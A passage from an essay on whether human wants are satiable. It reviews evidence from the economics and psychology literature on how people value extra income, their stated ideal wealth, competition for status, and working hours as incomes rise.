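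Ignoring new products could make estimates of η much too low. Suppose consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, the range of products grows by 1 per cent, and the interest rate is 3 percentage points higher than people's impatience alone would require. An economist who ignores new products divides 3 by 2 and gets η = 1.5. In Trammell's model, consumption of each product grows by only 1 per cent a year, so the true value is 3. With that value, having ten times as much of today's products would bring 99 per cent of all the benefit that having more of them could provide. The benefit from existing products could therefore be very close to its limit, even if new products meant that there was no limit overall.

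Trammell mentions that habits, or a wish to keep up with others, could also produce high saving, and he doesn't claim that new products are the main reason for it. His model assumes that each new product can add as much utility as the old ones did. If each new product could add only half as much as the one before it, endless invention would never add more than twice what the first one added. Whether new goods remove the ceiling therefore depends on whether future inventions will add as much utility as past ones, and we can't determine that by estimating η from today's spending.

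Almost all of this evidence also concerns money people spend on themselves and their households. Someone who has every comfort they want may still want to pay for strangers' malaria treatment, and the millionth course could do as much good as the first.

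## How much do people say they want?

Psychologists have asked people what they would want if money were no obstacle, which estimates of η reveal little about. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, surveyed 7,860 people in 42 community samples from 33 countries. They asked respondents to imagine their "absolutely ideal life", realistic or not, and to consider how much money they would want in it. Respondents then chose one of eight imaginary lotteries, with prizes from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the last. The largest prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

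*How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) used lotteries so that people wouldn't ask for less money to avoid the long hours, risky investments or even crime that large fortunes usually take. The researchers also told respondents that every lottery offered the same chance of winning, so nobody had to settle for a smaller prize to improve their odds. They reasoned that anyone with unlimited wants should choose $100 billion.

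Fewer than a quarter of respondents did. In 86 per cent of countries, most people chose $10 million or less. (This figure probably counts samples rather than countries, since 36 of the 42 samples is 86 per cent and no whole number of the 33 countries is.) In India and Russia, most people chose $1 million or less. In the United States, by contrast, most people wanted at least €95 million, or about $100 million, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research news service.

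Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth*, describes two peaks in the answers. Many people chose $1 million or $10 million, and the numbers then fell until very few chose $1 billion, but a large group chose $100 billion, the highest option. If people differed only in how much they wanted, the numbers should have kept falling. The second peak suggests that some respondents had no amount in mind and just took the most on offer.

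### The people who chose the maximum

The share who chose $100 billion ranged from 8 per cent in China to 39 per cent in Indonesia, with the United States at 32 per cent. People who chose it tended to be younger, to live in cities and to place more importance on power, success and independence. Gender, education, social class and political ideology made no meaningful difference. The choice was more common in countries where people accept inequality more readily and put the group before the individual. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* calls China an anomaly because it fits both descriptions but few people there chose the maximum.

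A country's level of economic development also made no difference to how many people chose the top prize. If prosperity satisfied people's wants, fewer people in rich countries should have chosen it, and if prosperity created new wants, more should have.

People who chose $100 billion were more likely than others to say they would use the money to address social problems, but most of them still planned to spend it on themselves. When Bain and Bongiorno asked about values, this group showed no more concern for helping others than anyone else did. The researchers asked about uses after people had picked a prize, so some respondents may have just needed a plausible use for $100 billion.

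Bain and Bongiorno describe this group as having unlimited wants, but the answers don't show that. Someone who chooses $100 billion over $10 billion has shown only that $10 billion is not enough. Still, even at 8 per cent of a sample, the group accounts for most of the money the sample wanted in total, which matters when combining people's values.

### The dispute over ten goods

According to Bain, economists responded to the study by citing earlier work by Easterlin, who had concluded that people's wants grow as fast as their possessions. *Income and Happiness* (Easterlin, 2001) used surveys in which Americans saw a list of ten expensive consumer goods, such as a second car or a vacation home, and said which belonged to "the life you'd like to have" and which they already owned. Easterlin compared the 1978 and 1994 answers of people born in the same years. The table shows how the average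 number of goods changed.

| Years of birth | Years of schooling | Change in goods wanted | Change in goods owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–64 | More than 12 | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| 1950–64 | 12 or fewer | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| 1935–49 | More than 12 | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| 1935–49 | 12 or fewer | +0.9 | +0.4 |

People owned more in 1994 than in 1978, but they also wanted more, and in the older generation wants grew faster than possessions. Wants rose most among people with more schooling, whose incomes also grew more. Easterlin compares this to an experiment in which people throw rings at a peg, choosing how far away to stand, and step back as they get better. In a 2021 book, which Bain quotes, he concluded that "the gap of unfulfilled wants remains the same".

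In a 2024 preprint, Bain and Bongiorno reanalysed 16 years of these surveys, with 11,865 respondents. About a third had no unfulfilled wants on the list, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. Bain accuses Easterlin of using selected parts of the data, of using education as a stand-in for income even though respondents had reported their incomes, and of treating some statistically insignificant results as findings.

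Some of this criticism is fair. In Easterlin's 2001 paper, the correlation between people's income and the number of goods they wanted was never higher than 0.14, so income accounted for at most 2 per cent of the variation. His use of education is easier to defend, because it let him follow roughly the same group for 16 years. The surveys interviewed different people each time, but few adults change their level of schooling after 30. He could not have followed income groups in the same way, because people move between them.

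The reanalysis also contradicts Easterlin less than it seems to. He argues that people start adult life with similar wants, whatever their income, so those who earn more can satisfy more of them. Among Americans aged 18 to 29 in 1978, income had no correlation with the number of goods people wanted but a correlation of 0.21 with the number they owned. Easterlin would therefore expect richer people to have fewer unfulfilled wants at any one time. Comparing richer and poorer people does not test his claim that wants grow as people get richer. The finding that a third of respondents wanted nothing more from the list is harder to reconcile with that claim, and with the textbook claim that new wants always replace old ones.

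Bain and Bongiorno have had trouble publishing the reanalysis. Bain reports that reviewers called the list a fundamental flaw, because ten goods cannot include everything people might want. This is a strong objection. Someone who owns eight of the goods can have at most two unfulfilled wants on the list, and someone who owns all ten can have none, even if they want a yacht. Unfulfilled wants on the list would therefore tend to fall with income even if people's wants as a whole never ran out. People may also want better versions of things they own, and the list does not record this.

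Bain replies that this is a double standard, since economists accepted Easterlin's conclusion from the same list. He adds that reviewers ignored or dismissed the answers to two broader questions that don't depend on any list. Only about half of respondents said they wanted a lot of money, and only about half wanted a job that pays much more than average. These answers are better evidence, though someone who doesn't want "a lot of money" may still want a little more than they have. This account of the reviews is Bain's own, and the reviewers might describe their objections differently.

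The complaint about a double standard is reasonable, but it does not fix the problem with the reanalysis. If a list of ten goods cannot show that wants end, it cannot show that they are endless either.

The share of Americans who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. Bain links this to cuts in public services, which left people more dependent on their own money. That explanation is tentative, because much else changed in those years. But the rise shows that a society's stated wants can grow within a generation.

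### Happiness, health and intelligence

Great wealth has drawbacks, such as unwanted attention, which might explain why many people stop at $10 million. It is harder to see why anyone would turn down better health. In *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, Hornsey and colleagues (2018) tested what they call the maximization principle, the assumption that people would choose as much of a good thing as possible if nothing prevented them. In two studies, with 2,392 and 6,239 participants, they asked people to choose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem, longevity and intelligence.

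Most people chose about 70 or 80 per cent of the highest possible level. They wanted to be very intelligent but not geniuses, and very happy but not happy all the time. People wanted less of all seven goods, including years of life, in what Hornsey and colleagues call holistic cultures, which emphasise contradiction, change and context. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that collectivism is unlikely to explain the difference.

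A tendency in some cultures to avoid the ends of a scale may partly explain why people in holistic cultures gave lower answers to other questions, but not fully, because Hornsey and colleagues found no difference between cultures on questions about the ideal society. A holistic outlook might also help to explain why so few people in China chose $100 billion, though Bain and Bongiorno's lottery did not test this.

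These results also affect how to read happiness surveys. If many people's ideal is 8 out of 10, a country with an average of 7.5 may be closer to what its people want than its distance from 10 suggests. This does not apply to the life-evaluation ladder, because its top step is defined as the best possible life.

However, people's moderate ideals for happiness or intelligence are weak evidence of how much money they want. Wealth has no natural maximum, whereas happiness does, at least on a survey scale. And someone who wants to live to 90 in good health may need very expensive medicine.

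### Desired income rises with actual income

Ideals would be a poor guide to satiation if they rose every time people came closer to them. Stutzer (2003) studied this in *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness*, using a survey of more than 6,000 people in Switzerland from the early 1990s. Interviewers asked people what monthly income they would consider "sufficient" for their household in their circumstances. The average answer was 4,422 francs, well below the average household income of 5,653 francs.

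People with 10 per cent more income named a sufficient income that was about 4.2 per cent higher. People with the same income named an amount about 1.9 per cent higher if the average income in their community was 10 per cent higher. Higher local prices may explain part of this difference between communities, but the effect was about twice as large among people who had contact with their neighbours.

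Stutzer's estimates make it possible to follow what happens when one person has twice the income of another:

1. If both consider the same income sufficient, the richer person's life satisfaction is about 0.30 points higher on a ten-point scale.
2. On average, however, the richer person's idea of a sufficient income is about a third higher.
3. This higher standard lowers their satisfaction by about 0.11 points, which leaves a gain of 0.19.

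Rising aspirations therefore cancel a little under 40 per cent of the benefit, so k in the treadmill formula is about 0.4. Stutzer cites earlier research by economists at Leiden, who estimated the loss at about 60 per cent.

The survey compares different people at one time, so other explanations are possible. People who understate their income may also understate what they need, and unhappy people may name a high figure because they hope money would help. When Stutzer left out the 137 least satisfied people, the effects shrank somewhat but did not disappear. A high-income household may also have a large mortgage, so its higher figure may reflect bills as much as desires.

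Aspirations seem to rise more easily than they fall. Among people with the same current income, those who had once been much better off named a sufficient income about 13 per cent higher than those whose finances had not changed. Those who had once been much worse off named one only about 4 per cent lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

Over several decades, aspirations may keep up with income completely. Easterlin cites a study by Rainwater which found that the income Americans thought necessary to get along rose in proportion to actual income per head between 1950 and 1986. Growth raises the neighbours' incomes too, which explains some of the difference from Stutzer's result. Stutzer's two effects together imply that if everyone's income rises by 10 per cent, the income people consider sufficient rises by about 6 per cent. New necessities could account for some of the rest.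 For example, a car may be a luxury until most employers assume everyone has one.

People adjust their standards less readily in some parts of life. Easterlin (2003), in *Building a Better Theory of Well-Being*, followed Americans born in the same decade and found that they rated their health lower as they aged. If they had fully lowered their expectations to match their health, the ratings should have stayed flat.

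"Sufficient" is also a much lower standard than "ideal". The Swiss survey asked separately what income would be "good" and "very good", so a household can have more than it considers sufficient and still want more. Stutzer's figures show that people's judgements about income depend partly on what they already have, but the figures are not satiation points.

### How much weight can the answers bear?

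Bain and Bongiorno's results are strong evidence against the claim that everyone says they want as much as possible. Someone who picks $10 million instead of $100 million, at the same odds, gives up $90 million they could have shared with their family or donated. Nobody would do this if everyone thought more money was always better.

But the money was imaginary, so respondents gave up nothing by choosing a smaller prize. Most people probably would not exchange a real winning ticket for one worth a tenth as much. Some respondents may have named the sum that an ideal life requires, even though they would happily accept more. Others may have wanted to seem modest.

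The list of prizes may also have influenced the answers. Because each prize was ten times the one before, a person who wanted $30 million had to choose either $10 million or $100 million. People who are unsure often choose something near the middle of a list, and $10 million was the fourth of eight options. Researchers could check for this by offering some respondents a list that starts at $1 million and others one that stops at $1 billion.

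A larger difficulty is that people can only go by the wants they have now. Easterlin describes small experiments by Kahneman and Snell in which people's predictions of how their tastes would change had little or no correlation with the actual changes. People also cannot ask for goods that don't exist yet, just as Trammell's medieval economists could not have imagined wanting anything but horses.

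A simple calculation shows how much it matters whether ideals move. Suppose someone with $100,000 says that $10 million would be ideal, and that their ideal rises by b per cent whenever their wealth W rises by 1 per cent:

ideal wealth = $10 million × (W / $100,000)^b

They have enough when W equals the ideal.

| b | Wealth at which they have enough |
|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million |
| 0.42 | about $280 million |
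| 0.6 | $10 billion |
| 1 | never |

The value 0.42 comes from Stutzer's estimate for one person getting richer, and 0.6 from his estimate for everyone getting richer. He measured the incomes that ordinary Swiss households considered sufficient, so applying his estimates to ideal fortunes is a guess, and the amounts in the table are only illustrations. Still, they show that a modest shift in ideals can move "enough" from a comfortable fortune to a billionaire's. People never reach "enough" if their ideals rise in full proportion to their wealth, as Rainwater's result suggests for the incomes people thought necessary.

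Even if everyone's ideal stayed at $10 million, almost nobody would reach it. A household on $50,000 a year would take 200 years to earn that much. At the rate Lindqvist and colleagues used to compare lottery prizes with incomes, $10 million is worth about $600,000 a year for 20 years. $10 million for each of the world's eight billion people would total $80,000 trillion, several hundred times what the world economy produces in a year. Bain nevertheless calls most people's ideal lives "actually quite moderate" and hopes that limited wants will make it easier to live sustainably.

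## Does competition for status keep demand growing?

Today $10 million buys a comfortable life almost anywhere, but it would buy less if everyone had that much. A lake house would cost far more, and nobody would admire the owner of a sports car. Economists call these positional goods because their value to the owner depends on how they compare with what others have. If people mainly want to be ahead of others, meeting everyone's present wants would only raise the standard each person has to beat. Keynes suspected this was true of what he called relative needs.

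### Scarce goods and signals

In 1899 the economist Thorstein Veblen described how people buy expensive things to display their wealth, which he called conspicuous consumption. He thought no general increase in wealth could satisfy this want, because each person wants to outdo the rest. An expensive watch signals wealth because poorer people can't easily afford it, so it would no longer set its owner apart if everyone could.

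In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch pointed out that some goods stay scarce however productive an economy becomes. A lake has room for only so many houses, and a company has one head. Suppose 100 families can live on a lake and everyone's income doubles. The same 100 families probably still get the houses, at about twice the price. People need more money to live there, but the extra spending goes to the sellers without adding any houses.

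This difference affects how many resources competition for status uses. Watches, cars and lavish weddings take labour and materials, so a contest to signal wealth through them uses more of both as it goes on. Bidding for a fixed number of lakeside houses doesn't use more resources unless people work longer hours to pay for them.

The economist Robert Frank argued in 1985 that concern about position also distorts what people buy. Neighbours can see a car but not a pension or a safe workplace, so people spend too much on cars and too little on pensions and safety. A larger car also makes the other cars in the street look smaller. Economists call this a positional externality, a harm to people who had no part in the purchase. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank argues that the harm often includes large economic costs that people can't easily avoid, as well as hurt feelings. For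 example, parents who refuse to join the bidding for houses near good schools may have to send their children to worse schools.

### Why the race need not stop

A small model shows how such a contest can continue at any level of wealth. Let c be one person's spending and C the average spending of a large group, and suppose that only the ratio c/C matters. For the shape of the curve, take η = 2, which has a ceiling:

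satisfaction = 1 − C/c

| Own spending | Average spending | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | 0 |
| $100,000 | $50,000 | 0.5 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | 0 |
| $50,000 | $100,000 | −1 |

If only one person doubles their spending, they gain 0.5. If everyone doubles their spending, they all return to 0. Someone who stays at $50,000 while the others double falls to −1, so people have a reason to spend more even if they only want to keep their place.

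Multiplying every dollar amount in the table by a thousand leaves the last column unchanged. People who all spend $50 million a year gain as much from pulling ahead as people who all spend $50,000. The ceiling does not end the competition, because it limits how satisfied a person can be with a lead over others, and no one's lead grows when everyone gets richer together. Even a satiation point would not end the competition if it were above the average. If everyone stopped wanting more once they had 10 per cent more than the average, they would all try to reach that point, and they could not all succeed.

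People also want food and warmth for their own sake, so a more realistic version adds a part that depends on consumption alone. Measure c and C as multiples of a starting level, as before, and give status a tenth of the weight:

satisfaction = (1 − 1/c) + 0.1 × (1 − C/c)

When everyone is at the starting level, a person who spends 10 per cent more gains 0.091 from the consumption itself and 0.009 from status. The two gains are equal once everyone is ten times richer, and status provides ten times as much as consumption once everyone is a hundred times richer. The weight of a tenth is only an assumption, but with any positive weight, status eventually provides most of the gain. Status can therefore account for most of what rich people gain from spending more, even if it hardly matters to poor people and rich people's other wants are nearly satisfied.

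### Choosing between more and more than others

Researchers can measure how much people care about position by asking them to choose between having more and having more than others. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway did this in 1998 with 257 staff and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. In one imaginary world, the respondent earned $50,000 a year and other people earned $25,000. In the other, the respondent earned $100,000 and other people earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both. About half chose the first world, giving up half their purchasing power to be ahead.

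The result is less extreme than it sounds, because someone could choose the first world and still care more about their own income than about other people's. If reference income in the treadmill formula is what other people earn, k is the share of a gain that disappears when everyone gains equally. In the second world, the respondent's own income is one doubling higher and other people's is three doublings higher, so the first world is better for anyone whose k is above one third. Half the respondents may have cared that much about position.

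Position mattered more for some goods than for others. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the 1998 study as finding that physical attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and holiday time the least. In a 2005 survey by the same researchers, health and safety were among the least positional. This fits Hirsch's idea fairly well, since intelligence helps people compete for a limited number of good jobs, while a holiday is about as pleasant whether or not the neighbours get a longer one.

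In the 2005 survey, respondents' incomes also had no significant influence on their answers, so there was no sign that richer people cared less about position. However, other answers are hard to explain by a wish to show off. People made more positional choices about public goods, such as neighbourhood playgrounds, than about private ones. They also made fewer positional choices about bad things, such as unpleasant dental procedures and potholes, than about good ones. If the wish to be ahead were fixed, it should not depend so much on whether a question describes a benefit or a nuisance.

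*Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?* (Grolleau and Saïd, 2008) repeated the approach in France and got mostly consistent results. But the choices in such surveys are hypothetical, and the two worlds differ in more than status. Even when told that prices are the same in both, a respondent may suspect that people with twice their income would get the best houses and schools.

Solnick's later research suggests that people want only a small lead over others. According to the University of Vermont, where she worked, Americans want to be "just ahead of the Joneses". One family can achieve this, but not all families can at once. If every household aims to spend 5 per cent more than the average and adjusts once a year, spending doubles about every 14 years without putting anyone ahead.

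### Other people's incomes

If position matters outside hypothetical surveys, people should be less satisfied when those around them earn more. Luttmer (2005) tested this in *Neighbors as Negatives*, using an American survey that interviewed the same people in the late 1980s and early 1990s. He matched their answers to average earnings in their local area, which typically had about 150,000 inhabitants. Among people with the same household income, those in higher-earning areas reported less happiness. A rise in neighbours' earnings reduced reported happiness about as much as an equal fall in one's own income, which implies a k close to 1.

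High earnings also push up rents, which could make people on a given income less happy even if they don't compare themselves with others. But the link was stronger among people who often socialised with their neighbours, and it is hard to see why rents would affect them more. In Switzerland, Stutzer found a similar difference in the link between local incomes and the income people considered sufficient.

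*Reference Income & Well-Being*, a more recent, unsigned online analysis of 2.1 million Gallup interviews from 2008 to 2017, found a smaller and less consistent result. Middle earners in the richest tenth of American counties placed themselves 0.13 steps lower on the life-evaluation ladder than middle earners in the poorest tenth. That is over half the gap between adjacent income bands in Kahneman and Deaton's study. High earners' ratings hardly differed between counties, and low earners rated their lives slightly higher in the rich ones. This is weak evidence because the analysis doesn't weight the interviews to represent the population. It also assigns each county a fixed income level, so it can't measure how people's ratings change when their neighbours become richer.

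Still, researchers have also found that richer neighbours can make people more satisfied. In a study of Russia in the 1990s, the economist Claudia Senik found that people were more satisfied when others with similar qualifications earned more. She suggests that in an unstable economy, people see others' incomes as a sign of what they might soon earn themselves. The economist Albert Hirschman had earlier compared this to a traffic jam in a tunnel, where drivers are at first pleased to see the next lane start moving. Rich neighbours may also pay for better schools and parks. Studies of neighbours measure the net effect, which could be small even if people strongly dislike being poorer than those around them.

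Changes in what people know about others' incomes separate these effects better, because they leave the incomes, rents and parks unchanged. Norway has long made tax records public, but most people had to visit an office to see them until newspapers put them online in 2001. Anyone could then easily look up a neighbour or a colleague. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) uses surveys from 1985 to 2013 to compare people before and after the change. The gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians grew by 29 per cent, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 per cent.

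If the gap in happiness rose from 100 to 129 after the change, the online records account for 29 of the 129, or 22 per cent. The full effect of comparison could be larger, because Norwegians already had some idea of what their neighbours earned. But some of the increase may have come from how others treated people after looking them up. In either case, information about relative income affected people's well-being without changing anybody's income.

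The economist David Card and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind at the University of California. They told a random selection of employees about a website that listed everyone's salary. Employees paid below the median for their group became less satisfied with their jobs, while those above it became no more satisfied. The curve in the model has the same lopsided shape, since people lose more by falling behind than they gain by getting ahead. The experiment also links comparison to behaviour, because the employees below the median became more likely to say they would look for another job.

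### From comparison to spending

The slope of the curve 1 − C/c is C/c², so if other people's spending doubles, an extra dollar of one's own becomes worth twice as much. The model therefore predicts that people will spend more when their neighbours do. With a logarithmic curve, the neighbours' spending would still make people less satisfied, but it wouldn't change the value of an extra dollar, so they would have no new reason to buy anything.

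Researchers can test the prediction with the Dutch Postcode Lottery. Each week it picks a random postcode, with 19 households on average, and gives cash and a new BMW to the people there who bought tickets. In a typical winning postcode, about a third of households receive roughly eight months' income each, while the rest receive nothing. Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2011), in *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors*, found substantial effects on households that had not won. According to figures the economist Chris Blattman quotes from a 2010 version of the paper, having a winner next door raised a household's chance of buying a car within six months by almost 7 percentage points, and its main car was half a year newer on average. After six months, the vast majority of BMW winners no longer had one.

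An earlier version of this work, *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock* (Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues, 2008), found effects of this kind only on cars and exterior home renovations. Neighbours can see both, so the result fits competition for status, though a household may also hire the builder it saw working next door. The paper found no drop in happiness among people living near winners, but it found no rise among the winners either, so the survey may have been too small to detect such changes.

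The Dutch neighbours may simply have liked new cars. To isolate the appeal of status, researchers would have to sell the same product with and without it. Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2017) came close to this with credit cards in *Status Goods*. They worked with an Indonesian bank that required new customers to earn about $35,500 a year for a platinum card but only $4,260 for a gold one. The platinum card is dark purple, with "Platinum" in large letters across the front. The bank telephoned 835 customers and offered some the platinum card and the others a nondescript card with the same benefits, such as a higher credit limit and access to airport lounges. It told both groups that it had picked them at random, so that the offer would not flatter them.

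At the same price, 21.0 per cent accepted the platinum card and 13.7 per cent accepted the plain one. About a third of the demand for the platinum card was therefore for the card itself rather than its benefits. By comparison, when the bank called back customers who had refused the benefits package and offered them a 25 per cent discount, take-up rose by only 3.7 percentage points.

Platinum customers were also more likely than others to use their card in bars and restaurants. Almost half of those who paid for restaurant meals with the platinum card gave up discounts or cash back that another of their cards offered. This suggests that they wanted other people to see the card. But when the researchers showed pictures of the gold and platinum cards to 500 people outside shops around Jakarta, only 59 per cent knew which required the higher income, so some of the platinum card's appeal may have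 been private pride.

Bursztyn and colleagues then tested what happens when a status signal becomes more common. The bank offered platinum customers a "diamond" card that cost more but had no extra benefits. The offer was accepted by 22 per cent of those who heard only about the card, and by 41 per cent of those who were also told that the bank had recently lowered the income requirement for platinum. This fits the idea of competition for status, because customers were more willing to pay for a new card when they learned that their old one had become less exclusive. However, the experiment had only 93 participants, and if the two groups were the same size, the margin of error is about as large as the 19-point difference.

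### When does the race need ever more resources?

Status competition creates unlimited demand for resources if more resources always help a person get ahead and standards rise in full proportion to what others have. If standards rise more slowly than that, the competition slows down by itself. Stutzer's estimates imply that the income people consider sufficient rises by 6 per cent when general prosperity rises by 10 per cent. If people raise their own spending targets at that rate when others spend more, each round of spending provokes a smaller one, and the total settles at a finite level. Luttmer's result suggests a stronger response, but he measured how people feel, and they may not spend to match.

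Unlike wealth, rank has an upper limit, so people who care only about their rank have nothing left to gain once they are first. Someone on $20,000 whose two colleagues earn $30,000 and $40,000 would also be no worse off if the colleagues earned ten times as much, because their rank would stay the same. But the amount people spend competing for first place can still grow without limit as they get richer, because each dollar they give up matters less to them. Suppose first place is worth 0.1 on the η = 2 scale, where consumption alone gives 1 − 1/c. The table shows the most a person would give up to win first place.

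| Consumption (multiple of start) | Largest share worth giving up | Amount given up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.09 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 100 | 91% | 91 |

The closer people are to satisfying their other wants, the more of their wealth they are willing to spend competing for status. How much they actually spend depends on their rivals. Two equally rich billionaires could each spend nearly all their wealth trying to build the longest yacht, but if one were far richer, that person could win by spending a small part of their wealth.

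Most people compare themselves with groups much smaller than the whole country. A doctor may be content to be the richest person in a village and never think about billionaires. Small groups also give more people a chance to come first. But the doctor's children may move to a city and compare themselves with bankers. The groups also overlap enough for standards to spread between them.

Psychologists have also claimed that respect from friends and colleagues matters more for well-being than wealth does, which they call the local-ladder effect. If so, most people could get the status they want without becoming rich, but the experimental evidence is poor. *The Local-Ladder Effect*, a FORRT page that tracks attempts to repeat the original study, reports that a large international replication in 2018 found no benefit. Reading descriptions of highly respected people changed participants' well-being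 by −0.04 standard deviations, compared with +0.57 in the original. Such a brief exercise may not change people's sense of their own standing, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of real respect. *Status and subjective well-being* (Anderson and Hildreth, 2024) describes earlier work on status and well-being as correlational, which leaves open whether respect makes people happier or happier people win more respect.

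Competition for status can be fierce and still use few resources when status comes from something other than wealth. Chess players compete for ratings, and scientists compete for citations. Even competing by spending may use few resources. A collector who pays $100 million for an old painting displays wealth, but the painting already existed, and the seller now has the money.

An experiment in *Status Goods* suggests that demand for expensive status signals can also shrink. Bursztyn and colleagues asked some of 405 online participants to write about an event that had made them proud, and the others to describe their media habits. Those who wrote about pride were willing to give up substantially less to get a luxury clothing voucher instead of an ordinary one. A similar test with 167 bank customers found an effect in the same direction but was too small to be conclusive. The researchers call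 this evidence suggestive, and it is not known whether the effect lasts.

Frank (2005) gives an evolutionary reason to expect people to keep caring about wealth. Even in severe famines there was some food, and it went to the people who had more than others. Those who cared most about how much they had compared with others would have worked hardest to stay ahead, and more of them would have survived to pass the trait on. The argument is plausible but hard to test. If it is right, people should care about being ahead of those nearby, since being richer than strangers in another valley would not have helped a hungry family get food.

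People can also limit a contest for status by agreement. Suppose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, but half of any gain in satisfaction disappears when everyone's income rises equally. Suppose also that the burden of work grows with the square of the hours, and that people who choose their hours individually work 40 a week. They would all be better off if everyone worked about 28 hours, but nobody will cut their hours alone because they would fall behind. A 50 per cent tax on earnings, with the revenue shared equally, would lead each person to choose about 28 hours. Frank proposes a remedy of this kind, modelled on pollution charges.

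## What do people do when they become rich?

How people behave is a stricter test of whether they have enough than what they choose in an imaginary lottery, because people who turn down paid work lose money, while respondents who picked $10 million gave up nothing real. As people get richer, they can work less, spend more or save more.

### The fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher by 2030, and that people might work three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He proposed the fifteen hours partly because he thought most people would be discontented with nothing to do.

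Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, finds that Keynes has so far been right about output per person and wrong about the working week. Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, put the average for people with jobs at 43 hours a week worldwide. In the richest third of countries, it was 34.5 hours in data from around 2005, which Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2016) collected for *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*

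Average working hours across all adults look closer to Keynes's forecast. Bick and colleagues found that the average adult in France, Italy, Spain and Belgium worked about 16 hours a week, but that figure includes students, pensioners and everyone else without a job. He imagined a short week for everybody, whereas people in rich countries tend to work long weeks in middle age and very little before or after.

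Working hours have fallen slowly. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2016) reports that hours per person fell by a little under 0.5 per cent a year across 25 countries from 1870 to 1998. At 0.45 per cent a year, a 40-hour week would take almost 220 years to shrink to 15. In the United States, hours per person have hardly changed since 1950, but only because a rise in the share of people with jobs offset a continued fall in hours per worker.

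### Income and substitution effects

A rise in wages gives people one reason to work more and another to work less. Suppose a plumber works 40 hours a week at $20 an hour and the wage doubles. An hour off now costs $40 instead of $20, which is a reason to work more, called the substitution effect. But the plumber is also richer and could earn the old $800 in 20 hours, which is a reason to take more time off, called the income effect. Hours fall only if the income effect is stronger.

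Which effect is stronger depends on how fast extra money loses its value. Let satisfaction be the isoelastic utility of consumption minus a burden of work that grows with the square of the hours, and suppose that people consume what they earn. The hours they choose then vary with the wage as follows:

hours ∝ wage^((1−η)/(1+η))

The table shows what the plumber would do after the wage doubles.

| How the plumber values more money | Hours a week | Weekly income |
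|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | 50 | $2,016 |
| η = 1 | 40 | $1,600 |
| η = 1.35 | 36 | $1,440 |
| η = 2 | 32 | $1,270 |
| Satiation point at $800 | 20 | $800 |

If η = 1, the two effects cancel. Boppart and Krusell point out that in models of this kind, hours fall only if doubling productivity more than halves the value of extra consumption, which means η is above 1. Falling hours are therefore evidence that η is above 1, which is also the condition that produces a ceiling on utility.

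Bick and colleagues found that hours worked per adult are about 0.15 per cent lower where output per hour is 1 per cent higher. Under the formula, this implies an η of about 1.35, between the main estimates from happiness surveys (1.26) and from the wider literature (1.61). The agreement is partly luck, because the same finding would imply an η of about 1.5 if the burden of work grew with the cube of the hours instead.

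The formula also gives an idea of what Keynes was assuming. For the work week to fall from 48 hours to 15, η has to be about 3.5 if wages are eight times higher, and about 11 if they are only four times higher. Keynes seems to have been right that extra income loses value fast enough for people to take some of it as free time, but he greatly overestimated how fast.

Shorter hours are evidence of only partial satiation. At an η of 1.35, a person whose wage doubles works 10 per cent less and consumes 80 per cent more, so most of the gain goes on goods. Free time is also something people want, and many ways of using it are expensive, so someone who works one day less each week to go sailing still wants things that money buys.

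### Did people choose to work less?

Gethin and Saez doubt that rising incomes shorten working hours at all. Their database covers 160 countries with 97 per cent of the world's people. They find that the young and the old work less as countries develop, but that schooling and public pensions explain this, and national income does not predict any further decline. Among people aged 20 to 59, total paid work stays about the same, because men work less and more women take jobs. Americans in this age group, including those without jobs, averaged about 30 hours a week in 1900 and average almost exactly the same today.

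This contradicts Bick and colleagues, who found that adults of all ages work less in richer countries. In their main sample, the average adult worked 28.5 hours a week in the poorest third of countries and 18.9 in the richest third. NBER's *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025), which uses the newer database, gives 23 hours in low-income countries, 26 in upper-middle-income countries and 20 in high-income ones. The estimates differ mainly for poor countries. Bick and colleagues accepted only surveys that covered the whole year and asked about actual hours, which left 11 poor countries. When they relaxed these conditions, their figure for the poorest third fell to about 27. The newer database has much better coverage, so its flatter pattern is probably closer to the truth, but seasonal farm work is hard to measure without surveys that run all year.

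Neither set of figures includes cooking, cleaning and childcare. Bick and colleagues have rough data for a smaller group of countries, where these tasks take about 25 hours a week in the poorest third and 18 in the richest. Total work may therefore fall as countries develop, even if paid work among people aged 20 to 59 does not.

Gethin and Saez attribute shorter hours in rich countries to rules on overtime, paid leave and the maximum working week. According to the NBER, working hours are about 20 per cent lower in countries with the strictest rules than in countries with none. But voters who want more free time may support such rules because they let everyone cut their hours together. If they want it because they are richer, holding the rules constant removes part of the effect of wealth. In a later paper, *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, Bick and colleagues took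 the opposite view, finding that income effects explain more of the difference between countries than taxes do. Their model has income effects built into it, so the result shows that this explanation can fit the data, but not that it is correct.

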